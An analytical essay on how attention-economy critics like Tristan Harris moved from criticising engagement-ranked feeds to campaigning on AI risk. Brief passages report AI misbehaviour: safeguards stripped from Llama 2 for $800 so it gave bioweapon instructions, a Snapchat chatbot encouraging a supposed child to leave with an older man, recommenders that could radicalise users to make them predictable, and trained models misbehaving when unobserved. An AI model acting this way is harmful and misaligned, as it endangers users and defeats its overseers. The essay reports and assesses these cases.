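# From Persuasive Technology to AI Risk: The Attention-Economy Critics and Their Track Record

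## What persuasive technology is and what its critics claimed

Persuasive technology is technology designed to change what people do or believe. The term comes from a laboratory at Stanford University that the behavioral scientist B. J. Fogg founded in the late 1990s. It covers both harmless uses, such as an app that reminds people to exercise, and contested ones, such as a social network designed to keep people scrolling. During the 2010s, a loose group of former technology employees, scholars and campaigners argued that the biggest platforms were using persuasion against their users' interests. They blamed the attention economy, the market in which companies compete for people's time and attention, usually to sell advertising. These attention-economy critics said the competition was damaging minds, children and democracies.

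The most visible critic is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco. From 2023, beginning with a talk called "The AI Dilemma", Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin applied much the same argument to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code instead of selecting items that already exist. That brought them into debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The weight the critics' views on AI deserve depends partly on how accurate their claims about the earlier technology were, so the exact wording of those claims matters.

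### From Stanford to Netflix

Harris studied at Fogg's laboratory as an undergraduate. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019, he recalled learning there about clicker training for dogs, habit formation and social influence. He also built a prototype app, Send the Sunshine, with a future co-founder of Instagram. It was meant to relieve depression, so the techniques were not tied to harmful uses. Harris traces his interest further back, to performing magic as a child. He told the senators that a magician need not be cleverer than the audience and only has to know where their minds are weak, an idea that underlies most of his later arguments.

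Google bought Harris's company in 2011, and he later became a design ethicist there. In 2013 he wrote a slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which went viral and, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective*, launched the Time Well Spent movement. Harris developed the idea with James Williams and Joe Edelman, and presented it publicly at a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014. They wanted designers to serve people's needs and values instead of measuring success by minutes spent on a device. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the phrase "time well spent" in 2018. Harris had left Google in December 2015, and he later told senators that he had tried to change the company from inside and failed, because companies lack the right incentive and move only under pressure from governments, shareholders, advertisers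 and the press.

Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando, a former product manager at the chipmaker Nvidia, founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. Its staff describe their method as analyzing incentives, and they like to quote the investor Charlie Munger, "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." The center also says that by examining incentives, its staff can "even predict how technology may impact us in the future".

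The argument reached its largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary by Jeff Orlowski that opened at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and on Netflix that September. About 38 million households watched it in its first four weeks on Netflix. The film cuts between a scripted family drama and interviews with Harris, Raskin and other insiders. In the drama, a teenage boy drifts into an extremist movement while three artificial intelligences, all played by one actor in a control room, work to raise his engagement, the platform's growth and its advertising income. Reviewers mostly praised the interviews, but several disliked the scripted scenes and thought the film treated the problem with too little nuance.

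Harris had company, and the others came at the subject from different directions:

- Raskin, who once led user experience at Mozilla Labs, invented infinite scroll, the page that loads more material whenever a reader nears the bottom.
- Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube, founded AlgoTransparency, a project that records which videos YouTube recommends.
- Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, turned on the company in his book *Zucked* (2019) and contributed to Harris's Senate statement of the same year.
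- Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, told readers to quit altogether in *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018).
- Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies were turning records of private behavior into predictions for sale.
- Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies protest movements, warned in a 2018 newspaper column that YouTube was leading viewers toward ever more extreme videos.

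### How engagement ranking works

Much of what these people said concerns one kind of software. A recommender system predicts which items a user will respond to and chooses or orders what the user sees. Engagement ranking is the version that most social platforms run: it orders items by the predicted chance of clicks, likes, comments, shares or watch time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sets out the logic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and he insists that the core of it is simple, however hard the engineering. It runs like this each time someone opens a feed:

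1. Software gathers candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, this step yields about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, who traced the company's published code from the timeline backward.
2. For each candidate, a machine-learned model predicts each possible response: the chance that this user will like the post, the chance of a reply, and so on. The prediction draws mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts.
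3. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, a number that the company has picked to express how much it values that response.
4. It adds up the results to get one score per post.
5. It sorts the posts by score, highest first. Companies then make adjustments, for example to stop one prolific author from filling the whole feed.

The score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the predicted chance of a response and each *w* is its weight, with one term for every response the company counts. An invented example with two posts shows what the weights do. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

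| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 15 = 0.175 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.35 |

Post B ranks first, although only half as many people would like it. If the company cut the weight on comments to 3, Post A would narrowly win, even though nobody's tastes had changed. The two posts tie at a weight of about 3.3.

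So much of the responsibility lies in how the platform sets the weights. As Li and Gao (2026) explain well in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, predicting how users will react is a forecasting task, but the platform must judge what each reaction is worth. Real weights are as lopsided as the invented ones. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026. Facebook's 2018 formula, which Narayanan pieced together from leaked documents, weighted a reshare at 30 times a like, until the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. YouTube instead mainly targets expected watch time. Until 2012 it targeted clicks, which led to a flood of misleading and sexualized thumbnails.

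Companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure clicks and minutes immediately. A company may want revenue, loyal customers and even a healthier public debate, but nobody can measure what a single post contributes to any of these. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy objective, a measurable goal that a system pursues in place of what people want from it. The critics' case rests on the difference between the two. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

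Narayanan's account of how platforms work differs in some ways from the popular one. Platforms do employ psychologists, but to help design the interface. The ranking models contain hardly any human theory of what hooks people and instead rely on patterns in past behavior. They are also not very accurate at predicting what an individual will engage with. On most platforms, a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute guide. The models do better in aggregate, at identifying what will be popular with large audiences or suit a small niche.

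Outsiders know only part of this. The code Twitter published in 2023 left out the engagement formula, and the company had to release the weights separately. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, called this the first time a major platform had published such a formula. He also noted that the trained models stayed private, so nobody could run the system to see why it recommended a given tweet. In the later release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the public code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The published values may also differ from those in use. For example, the code shows a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, but the company can override this default in the live system. Most researchers have had to study the platforms from outside, using methods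 such as sock-puppet audits, in which they run automated accounts and record what the platform recommends to them.

### What Harris told the Senate

Harris appeared before Senate subcommittees on June 25, 2019 and April 27, 2021. The printed record of the first hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), contains his spoken remarks and a longer written statement. Senator John Thune had called that hearing partly to prepare a bill that would let people use platforms without algorithms driven by their personal data. At the second hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27* (2021), Harris spoke alongside executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Much of his testimony is metaphor, but it also makes claims that can be checked against evidence.

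The most famous concerns extremism. YouTube wants to maximize watch time, Harris wrote in 2019, and so it tilts "the entire ant colony of humanity towards crazytown". He named this "algorithmic extremism" and backed it with a list:

- YouTube recommended anorexia videos to teenage girls who had played videos about diets.
- It recommended flat-Earth conspiracy videos to people watching footage of the Moon landings, hundreds of millions of times before the company demoted them. (A summary attached to the same statement has only "millions".)
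- It recommended videos by the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones 15 billion times.
- More than half of the fascist activists in a study by the investigative group Bellingcat credited the internet with their conversion, and they discussed YouTube more than any other site.

The list drew on a figure from YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, who said that recommendations drove 70% of the site's traffic. At a 2021 hearing, Harris shifted his focus from extreme content to people seeing separate realities. He said that someone who clicks on a few articles against masks will go on to see endless evidence against masks, while a neighbor who clicks the other way will see the opposite. This is a claim about filter bubbles, in which personalization shows people mostly what they already agree with, rather than rabbit holes, which lead people step by step to more extreme material. Alexandra Veitch of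 YouTube answered at the same hearing that the company had made more than 30 changes to its recommendations, starting in January 2019. She said that U.S. watch time on "borderline" videos recommended from channels people had not subscribed to fell by 70% that year. A test of Harris's claim therefore has to specify which year's version of YouTube it covers.

He relied on academic studies for his claims about polarization and falsehood. Citing an MIT study of Twitter, he wrote that fake news spreads six times faster than real news because it is free to evolve to fit what people already believe. He also cited a finding by New York University psychologists that each word of moral outrage in a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17%. He concluded that platforms discriminate against civility, thoughtfulness and nuance. Two years later he told the senators more bluntly that the business model makes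 people worth more when they are "addicted, outraged, polarized, narcissistic, and disinformed", and that ten years of it had broken up the shared reality a country needs in order to act.

Harris traced addiction to small design features. He compared pulling down a feed to refresh it to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Infinite scroll, he said, removes the cues that tell people to stop, as a glass that refilled itself would keep them drinking. He argued that follower counts and likes then get people hooked on attention from one another, which is cheaper for the company than holding their attention itself. He also said that average focus was dropping as people juggled several streams at once, but he gave no figure. In writing, he reported that "high depressive symptoms" among girls aged 13 to 18 rose 170% between 2010 and 2017. In speech, he applied the 170% to girls aged 10 to 14 over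 eight years. He wrote that follower counts and likes "helped fuel" a mental health crisis, but when speaking he treated social media as its cause. On photo filters, he cited a 2018 survey in which 55% of plastic surgeons had seen patients who wanted mainly to look better in selfies, up from 13% in 2016.

Harris also said that when someone presses play, YouTube wakes up a "voodoo doll" of that person, made from every past click and like, and tests videos on it to predict which will keep the person watching. He compared the user's position to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. He said that platforms in 2019 could already infer loneliness, low self-esteem, personality traits, an approaching romance and a person's sexuality "before you know it yourself". Facebook, he added, could warn an advertiser that a mother was about to switch brands of diapers. He concluded that platforms have the kind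 of power over users that a therapist, lawyer or priest has, and that the law should bind them accordingly. He moved freely between the claim that platforms can predict what people will do and the larger claim that they can predict what will manipulate them.

Harris treated deepfakes, synthetic recordings that imitate real people, as the end point of the progression and called them "checkmate on the limits of the human mind". He also expected AI to become exponentially better at predicting what will manipulate people. So he was already making a claim about generative AI in 2019, at a hearing about feeds.

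### "Human downgrading"

Harris told the senators that addiction, distraction, fake news, polarization and teenage suicide form an interconnected system, and that all of it results from the race for attention. The Center calls this system "human downgrading", by which it means that companies downgraded people's attention spans, civility, mental health, critical thinking, relationships and democracy while upgrading their machines.

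The written statement argues that one harm leads to another. Shorter attention spans leave room only for short messages about complicated problems, and these please half their readers and enrage the rest. Outrage spreads further, so people attack the least charitable reading of what others wrote, and those under attack grow defensive. Trust falls, people become isolated, and isolated people are more open to conspiracy theories. Eventually people can no longer agree on what their problems are, let alone fix them. Harris used the word "existential" in 2019 because of this last step. He meant that a society that has disabled its own ability to make good choices will fail at everything else, including climate change, not that machines would escape control.

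The idea has practical appeal because a single cause might have a single remedy. If the harms have separate causes, reformers face what the Center called an infinite game of whack-a-mole. Harris even said that human downgrading is easier to reverse than climate change, since only about 1,000 people would need to change what they are doing.

But the claim that these harms form a single system goes beyond the claims about each harm. Engagement ranking could spread falsehood while teenage depression had mostly other sources, or the reverse, and in either case one item on the list would be right but the claim of a single system would be wrong. Harris also described the cause in more than one way. In 2019 he said that it had all happened because of the advertising business model, but he also named as "the cause" a growing asymmetry between the power of technology and the limits of human nature.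 In 2021 he told senators that the model at fault was "not the advertising" but one in which everybody can speak and go viral to millions. A platform funded by subscriptions should do much less damage if advertising is the root cause, but it might do just as much if the root cause is virality.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for content policy, disputed the premise about incentives at a 2021 hearing transcribed by Rev. She said that pushing people toward extreme content was not in Facebook's financial or reputational interest, because the company would gain a few extra minutes on the site but lose users who had a worse time there. Senator Chris Coons, who chaired the hearing, replied by citing a press report that Facebook still tied employees' pay to growth and engagement. Bickert said that engineers did not receive incentives "simply to increase time on the site". Both sides accept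 that companies follow their interests, but they disagree about how far ahead companies look when judging those interests and whether their internal targets match them.

### Descriptions, causes and forecasts

Harris makes three kinds of claims, and he often combines them in a single sentence. Some describe how a product works or what it shows people, some say that the product changed people or society, and some predict what will happen. A researcher with access to the product could settle the first kind. To test the second, a researcher needs a way to separate the product's effects from other causes, and to test the third, a researcher mostly has to wait.

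| Claim | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh remove stopping points and deliver unpredictable rewards | Description of design | The products, designers' accounts, company documents |
| YouTube follows a video with more extreme ones | Description of design | Sock-puppet audits; the company's own logs |
| Recommendations make viewers more extreme | Causal | Records of real viewers over time; trials that change what they see |
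| Engagement ranking polarizes users and favors falsehood | Causal | Trials that give some users a different feed; comparisons of how true and false stories travel under different rankings |
| Design addicts users, shortens attention and harms teenagers | Causal | Trials in which people cut their use; comparisons of groups that gained access at different times |
| Platforms can predict what will manipulate a person | Description (the prediction) and causal (the manipulation) | Accuracy on behavior the model has not seen; tests of whether targeted messages change minds |
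| Human downgrading is one system with one cause | Causal | Whether the harms rise and fall together, and whether removing the supposed cause reduces all of them |
| Deepfakes will defeat human judgment | Forecast | Later events; tests of whether people can tell fakes from real recordings |
| AI will grow ever better at predicting what manipulates people | Forecast | The same measurement repeated over years |

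Evidence for a claim in one row is easy to mistake for evidence for a claim in another. Suppose an audit finds that YouTube offers flat-Earth videos to an automated account that has watched Moon landings. That is evidence of what the system recommends, but it doesn't show whether many people clicked, whether those who did came to believe anything new, or whether they were already looking for such videos. The finding that fake news spread six times faster on Twitter has a similar limit, since it cannot by itself separate the effect of the ranking from that of the people retweeting. Narayanan is wary of blaming either the algorithm or human nature alone. He regards rabbit holes and online negativity, where they exist, as products of the two interacting, and says that researchers are not close to observing those feedback loops in full.

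The social claims are even harder to test. Researchers usually establish cause by changing the feed for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. As the Knight First Amendment Institute guide explains, this method assumes that one user's behavior does not affect another's. A harm to democracy breaks that assumption because it would also reach the comparison group and people with no account. A trial that finds no effect on individual users is therefore strong evidence against the claim that feeds change individuals during the trial, but weaker evidence against the claim that they changed a country over ten years. Because no feasible experiment can test that second claim, its supporters have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons between countries or periods.

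Harris's forecasts are harder to score than forecasts should be, because he seldom attached a date or a quantity to them. "This will only get worse" has no deadline, and there is no agreed way to recognize "checkmate." Scoring the deepfake prediction requires first deciding how many people have to fall for how many fakes, and by when.

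## How the critics moved from social media to AI

When Harris first met people who worried about AI, at a conference of effective altruists around 2015, he thought they had picked the wrong problem. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They seemed to him obsessed with a "virtual risk", since AI was nowhere near the abilities they feared, and oblivious to social media, which he saw as a runaway AI that already existed and pursued one narrow goal at the expense of everything else. Harris told this story to the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) in April 2026 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He admitted that he had been "really wrong" once AI began to improve quickly.

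### Recommenders as the first misaligned AI

The two camps had more in common than the anecdote suggests. Harris's written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019 has a section headed "Using AI to extract attention". He wrote that a company can take control of human behavior either by building better AI to predict what will manipulate people or by simplifying people until they are easy to predict. He said that Google and Facebook were doing both, and concluded, "This is checkmate humanity." The privacy profession's trade press also treated the hearing as one about AI, and IAPP's *US Senate grapples with how to regulate artificial intelligence* led with his testimony.

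Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known researchers on AI risk, published a very similar argument that year in his book *Human Compatible*. If a company rewards a learning system for clicks, the system can get them by learning what each user likes. Over time, it can get more by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict, even if nobody at the company intends or notices this. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system could get more clicks by making users' views more extreme.

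Russell's mechanism requires the system to learn from a user's behavior over a long period, so that training rewards a change in taste today that brings more clicks next month. Popular retellings tend to omit this condition. Training does not reward software for changing people if the software scores each post only by the immediate response it will get. Such software might still change people as a side effect.

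On May 7, 2019, Vendrov and Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposing recommender systems as a cause for the movement to fund. They opened with a quotation from the Center for Humane Technology saying that technology would exceed human vulnerabilities long before it surpassed human abilities. They argued that Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter were using thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power to pursue poor proxy objectives. They therefore saw recommenders as an alignment problem that people could work on immediately, and thought the lessons might apply to more powerful systems. One reader replied that the post had not shown there was a major problem. He thought that without a clear fault to fix, changing systems of that size could as easily do harm as good.

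Others on the forum were more enthusiastic. *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* suggested that a well-aligned recommender could steer donors toward effective charities and help treat depression. In December 2020 Harris was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the same movement. After the interview, the host asked effective altruists to do their own research on aligning recommenders, according to *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast*, a listener's post on the forum.

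By 2021 the critics' slogan, "time well spent", had entered the technical literature. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reviewed cases in which companies had changed their recommenders to serve human values, and it listed "time well spent" among those values. So before ChatGPT was released, Harris and at least some alignment researchers already agreed that a powerful system was optimizing for a bad proxy. They disagreed mainly about whether worse problems would follow.

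### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris says he did not want to switch subjects. In January 2023, a month or two after ChatGPT's launch, friends who had moved to the AI labs called to tell him that a large jump in capability was coming, meaning GPT-4, and that the race between the companies was out of control. He recalled to the podcaster Chris Williamson, in another interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that the callers wanted him to use his connections in Washington to alert the institutions there. He wondered at first why they needed him, when perhaps a thousand people had worked on AI safety for a decade. He concluded that those people had written many papers but brought about very little policy.

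He and Raskin then interviewed about 100 people in the field and turned the results into a talk, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The recording is dated March 9, 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* says the talk has had 3.6 million views and cites it as proof that the organization can "see around corners". That page also describes industry insiders approaching the Center, but dates this to the spring rather than January. Neither account names the insiders, so the speakers are the only source for this part of the story.

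The talk rests on three rules of technology, which Harris and Raskin, in *The AI Dilemma*, set out near the start:

1. Whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to be forgotten until computers could remember people forever.
2. A technology that confers power starts a race.
3. If the players do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single player can stop it.

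The speakers use social media as their example. They call it humanity's "first contact" with AI, in this case AI that curates content, and say that humanity lost. The harms they list are much the same as those Harris had described to the Senate. In their explanation, the top layer was the companies' promises to connect friends and help small businesses, which the speakers accept as true. Beneath it were the familiar complaints about addiction or disinformation, and beneath those was the race for attention, which caused all the problems. By the time people understood this, elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives depended on the platforms, and it was too late to pull them out. The speakers call this entanglement. Entanglement makes the talk urgent, because "second contact", with AI that creates content, had only just begun.

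The speakers spend much of the hour explaining what had changed. They say that since 2017 researchers have been able to treat text, images, sound, DNA and even brain scans as kinds of language, using one design called the transformer, so an advance in any field now helps all the others. They show one system that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan, another that tracks people in a room using Wi-Fi signals, and a third that copies a voice from three seconds of audio. They dwell on emergent abilities, which are skills that appear as a model grows although nobody trained it for them, such as answering questions in Persian. They compare the main method for making models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to clicker training for dogs, which Harris had studied at Stanford. They say a nine-year-old trained that way would misbehave as soon as the adults left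 the room.

Here the critics' argument differs from the one they made about feeds. They had argued that recommender systems did harm by pursuing the wrong goal. The new systems, they said, were "not even optimizing for anything in particular", and were dangerous because they could help anyone find holes in software, run scams, blackmail people, or write a personal religion for every extremist. These harms don't require a bad proxy objective, only a capable model and a company in a hurry to release it. The talk illustrates the hurry with the time each product took to reach 100 million users, which was four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half years for Instagram, and two months for ChatGPT.

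Harris and Raskin applied their older argument to chatbots. Companies had raced "to the bottom of the brain stem" for attention, they said, and would now race for intimacy, because whichever chatbot became a person's closest relationship would win. They imagined a system called AlphaPersuade that would play a game of persuasion against itself millions of times, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had played Go, until it was better at changing minds than any human. They also informally tested Snapchat's chatbot, which the company had just put at the top of its users' lists of friends. One of the speakers posed as a child who was about to go away with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot replied with encouragement.

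The talk makes two arguments that rest on different evidence. Experience with engagement ranking is relevant to the race for intimacy, where a company again wants more of a user's time and trust, but much less relevant to whether a model will help someone hack a bank.

Harris and Raskin told the audience that they were not there to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", the scenario in which an AI smarter than humans improves itself and carries out a badly worded request in a way that harms everyone, although they called it a "significant and real concern". But a listener could easily have missed that disclaimer, because they began and ended with a figure about extinction. They said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would die out because they couldn't control AI, and that nobody would board a plane if half its engineers gave those odds of a crash.

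Their requests were modest compared with that figure. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large models "selectively" while research continued. They compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground, and said that the makers should have to show a model was safe, as the makers of drugs and aircraft do. They also passed on two suggestions from people they had consulted, that companies check who is getting access to a new model and pay for the damage if it leaks.

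They answered the objection that China would win by arguing that reckless release had already weakened American society once, through social media, and that Chinese developers were advancing partly by copying models that American companies had opened or failed to guard. They also made forecasts for specific dates, including that 2024 would be the "last human election".

### From slower release to a mass movement

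About two weeks after asking for slower release, Harris and Raskin supported a pause on training. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which they both signed. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter allowed for other AI research, so it did not flatly contradict the talk. But a pause on training goes further than a pause on release, because it also stops a company from building the next model privately.

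In September that year Senator Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a closed meeting whose attendees included Harris, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to press reports, Harris told them that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safeguards from Meta's open model Llama 2, and that it then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Harris, who had gone to the Senate four years earlier to talk about social media feeds, was now arguing about who should be able to download an AI model.

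Harris and Raskin wanted to reach a wider audience with an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it, and President Reagan said it left him greatly depressed. Their 2023 talk, "The AI Dilemma", discussed the film at length. Soon after ChatGPT came out, they contacted Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who had made the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Wang had already listened to hundreds of hours of their podcast. Kwan sent a recording of the talk to a third producer, Ted Tremper, and described it as a move from the brain stem to intimacy. The producers told this history in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*.

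The finished film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. In it, co-director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. People who fear the technology frighten him, some by talking about human extinction. His wife tells him to find hope, so he meets the enthusiasts. He then interviews three of the five chief executives he had hoped to question, and none reassures him. The film-makers interviewed more than 40 people on camera, and Raskin thinks both optimists and pessimists will recognize their own views. He may be right, but the film is hardly an independent assessment of his and Harris's case, since they prompted it and appear in it.

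Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* told readers to see the film and then join the Human Movement, a campaign for what it called "a more humane AI future". On the Center's podcast, Raskin explained the need for the movement by describing a pair of scales with trillions of dollars of investment in AI that nobody can control on one side. He said the only thing he could think of that was heavy enough to go on the other side was all of humanity. The Center's AI Roadmap is more specific and pairs seven principles with laws and design standards.

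The allies are a mixed group. *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology's page for the film, lists Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, alongside the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish policy institute, and the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk. The Center for Humane Technology also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, lists faith groups, labor unions, conservative media voices and progressive organizations among the declaration's backers. The campaign about teenagers' phones already had supporters in both American parties, and some of them went on to support the AI campaign.

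"The AI Dilemma" had listed the AGI apocalypse and the automation of jobs among the things it was not about, but by April 2026 Harris was talking about both. He told Williamson that OpenAI's mission amounted to replacing all paid mental work, and that some in the company expected to build a superintelligent "god" and own the world economy with it. To Sam Harris he listed mass joblessness, teenage suicides linked to chatbots, the taking of copyrighted work and the military race, and blamed them all on the arms race between developers, which he called "the only story that matters". Human downgrading had likewise been a long list of harms attributed to one cause.

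In the same conversation, he cited his record on social media. "Literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," he said, then added that he and his colleagues had foreseen the direction but not every detail. That October, Democracy Now!'s broadcast *The AI Doc* (2026) introduced him as "a leading AI safety advocate". Eleven years earlier, he had found AI safety frustratingly remote.

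### Who paid

One grant record, the Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023), ties funding directly to the Center's AI work. The institute, which had organized the open letter, recommended $500,000 for "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", where "xrisk" means existential risk. The record is dated October 19, 2023, seven months after the talk, and nothing in it suggests that the grant paid for the talk. In Techdirt (2024), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who regards the whole campaign as a panic, pointed to the institute's funding of Harris's advocacy.

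How large was half a million dollars to the Center? The tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* allow a rough answer:

| Year to June | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 2022 | $2.2 million | $3.4 million |
| 2023 | $9.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2024 | $3.3 million | $6.3 million |

The grant equals about 5% of contributions in the bumper year, or 15% of contributions the year after. The bumper year includes the launch of ChatGPT and the talk, but it began in July 2022, before either, and the totals do not show who gave what or why. Harris earned just under $250,000 in each of the four years, so the turn to AI did not raise his salary.

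Most of the donors identified in other records are general funders of work on technology and democracy. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a list compiled from tax filings, shows $1 million from George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society and $800,000 from the Omidyar Network Fund, all in 2020 and 2021, and $1 million from the Lavin Family Foundation in 2023. The largest entry, almost $1.9 million, is from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for individual donors, so the list doesn't show who gave the money. In 2025 the Packard Foundation gave $600,000 over three years. According to Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology*, $450,000 was general support and the rest was for a map of promising ways to change technology's course.

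The Center had several million dollars a year before AI-risk donors arrived, so none of this supports a theory that they created it. For anyone counting how many organizations agree, the phrase about "messaging cohesion" matters more than the sum, because if a funder pays an organization to help a field speak consistently, its agreement with the rest of that field is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

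### The critics who went elsewhere

Not all the attention-economy critics agreed with Harris and Raskin about AI. Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest early backer, argued in an April 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.", that people should think of the technology as a tool, not a creature. He sees a language model as a new way of combining what many humans have written, and he thinks talk of an alien mind obscures their contribution. He proposes "data dignity", under which a system would trace its output to the people whose work shaped it most, so that they could be credited or paid. Lanier does see a danger in AI, but he told *The Guardian* in March 2023 that it was more likely to drive people insane than to destroy them.

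Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, at first treated AI as something that would worsen existing problems with social media. In May 2023, he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI was about to make social media much more toxic by filling it with fakes, supplying skilled artificial influencers and making it harder for children to stop using it. Most of the reforms they proposed were for platforms, such as verifying users and raising the minimum age to 16.

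Zeynep Tufekci has been more direct about the disagreement. Her December 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, was titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" She argued that both doomsayers and optimists focus on the moment when machines match or surpass human intelligence, and so overlook how generative AI makes difficult things easy without reaching that level. Societies have long relied on that difficulty, for instance when a teacher takes a good essay as proof that a student did the work, or a court takes a video as proof that something happened. Once anyone can produce essays and videos in seconds, they no longer serve as proof, and the result can be chaotic even if AI stays under human control.

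Joe Edelman, Harris's collaborator on Time Well Spent, turned to AI models. He co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, which received early funding from OpenAI, to pursue a question left over from the earlier campaign about how designers can find out what people value, as opposed to what they click on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman described one method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviews a person about how an AI ought to answer a hard question, such as a request for advice about abortion, and condenses the person's answer into a short statement of a value. Other participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation. Their judgments form a "moral graph", which developers could use to train a model.

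They tried this on 500 Americans chosen to be representative, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. That is encouraging on such divisive topics, but it measures satisfaction with the procedure, not whether a model trained on the graph would treat people better.

These critics agree with Harris on a good deal about feeds, but being right about the attention economy evidently does not commit anyone to his view of AI. Lanier and Tufekci doubt that a superhuman machine is the right thing to worry about. Haidt and Schmidt worried first about what AI would do to platforms, and Edelman thinks the problem of values can be partly solved with a lab's help.

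### What became of the old argument

Harris and Raskin carried the main arguments of their social media critique over to AI. They still argue that incentives explain outcomes, that no company can leave the race on its own, that many harms have one source, and that the time to act is before society comes to depend on the product. They also still say that technology exploits human weakness, which they now describe as a race for intimacy.

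When the critics turned to AI, they blamed a different cause. In 2019 Harris blamed an advertising business that paid for attention. In the AI version, companies race to release models and win markets, and beyond that to build a machine that can do all mental work. Advertising and badly chosen metrics hardly matter to this race, which would continue even if companies charged a subscription for every chatbot and didn't track how long people used it.

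Harris later added unemployment and loss of control to his warnings, reversing something he used to say. He opened his 2019 testimony by complaining that people worried about when technology would overwhelm human strengths and take their jobs, and so missed the earlier point when it overcame human weaknesses. By 2026 he was also warning that it would overwhelm human strengths. He had learned how products exploit weakness during his years at Stanford and Google, but he started with what people who called him and about 100 interviewees told him about whether a machine will outdo people at everything.

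## The case that AI repeats the incentives of social media

The continuity argument is the claim that the incentives behind social media's harms also drive AI, so that knowledge of the first helps to predict the second. Harris and Raskin usually tell it as a story about one industry and then another. As a list of premises, in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Companies race. A company that holds a product back loses ground to one that does not, so no company can afford to be careful alone.
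2. The race rewards a proxy objective. Nobody can easily measure whether a chatbot improves a person's life, but managers and investors can count users, subscribers and hours, so companies build for those.
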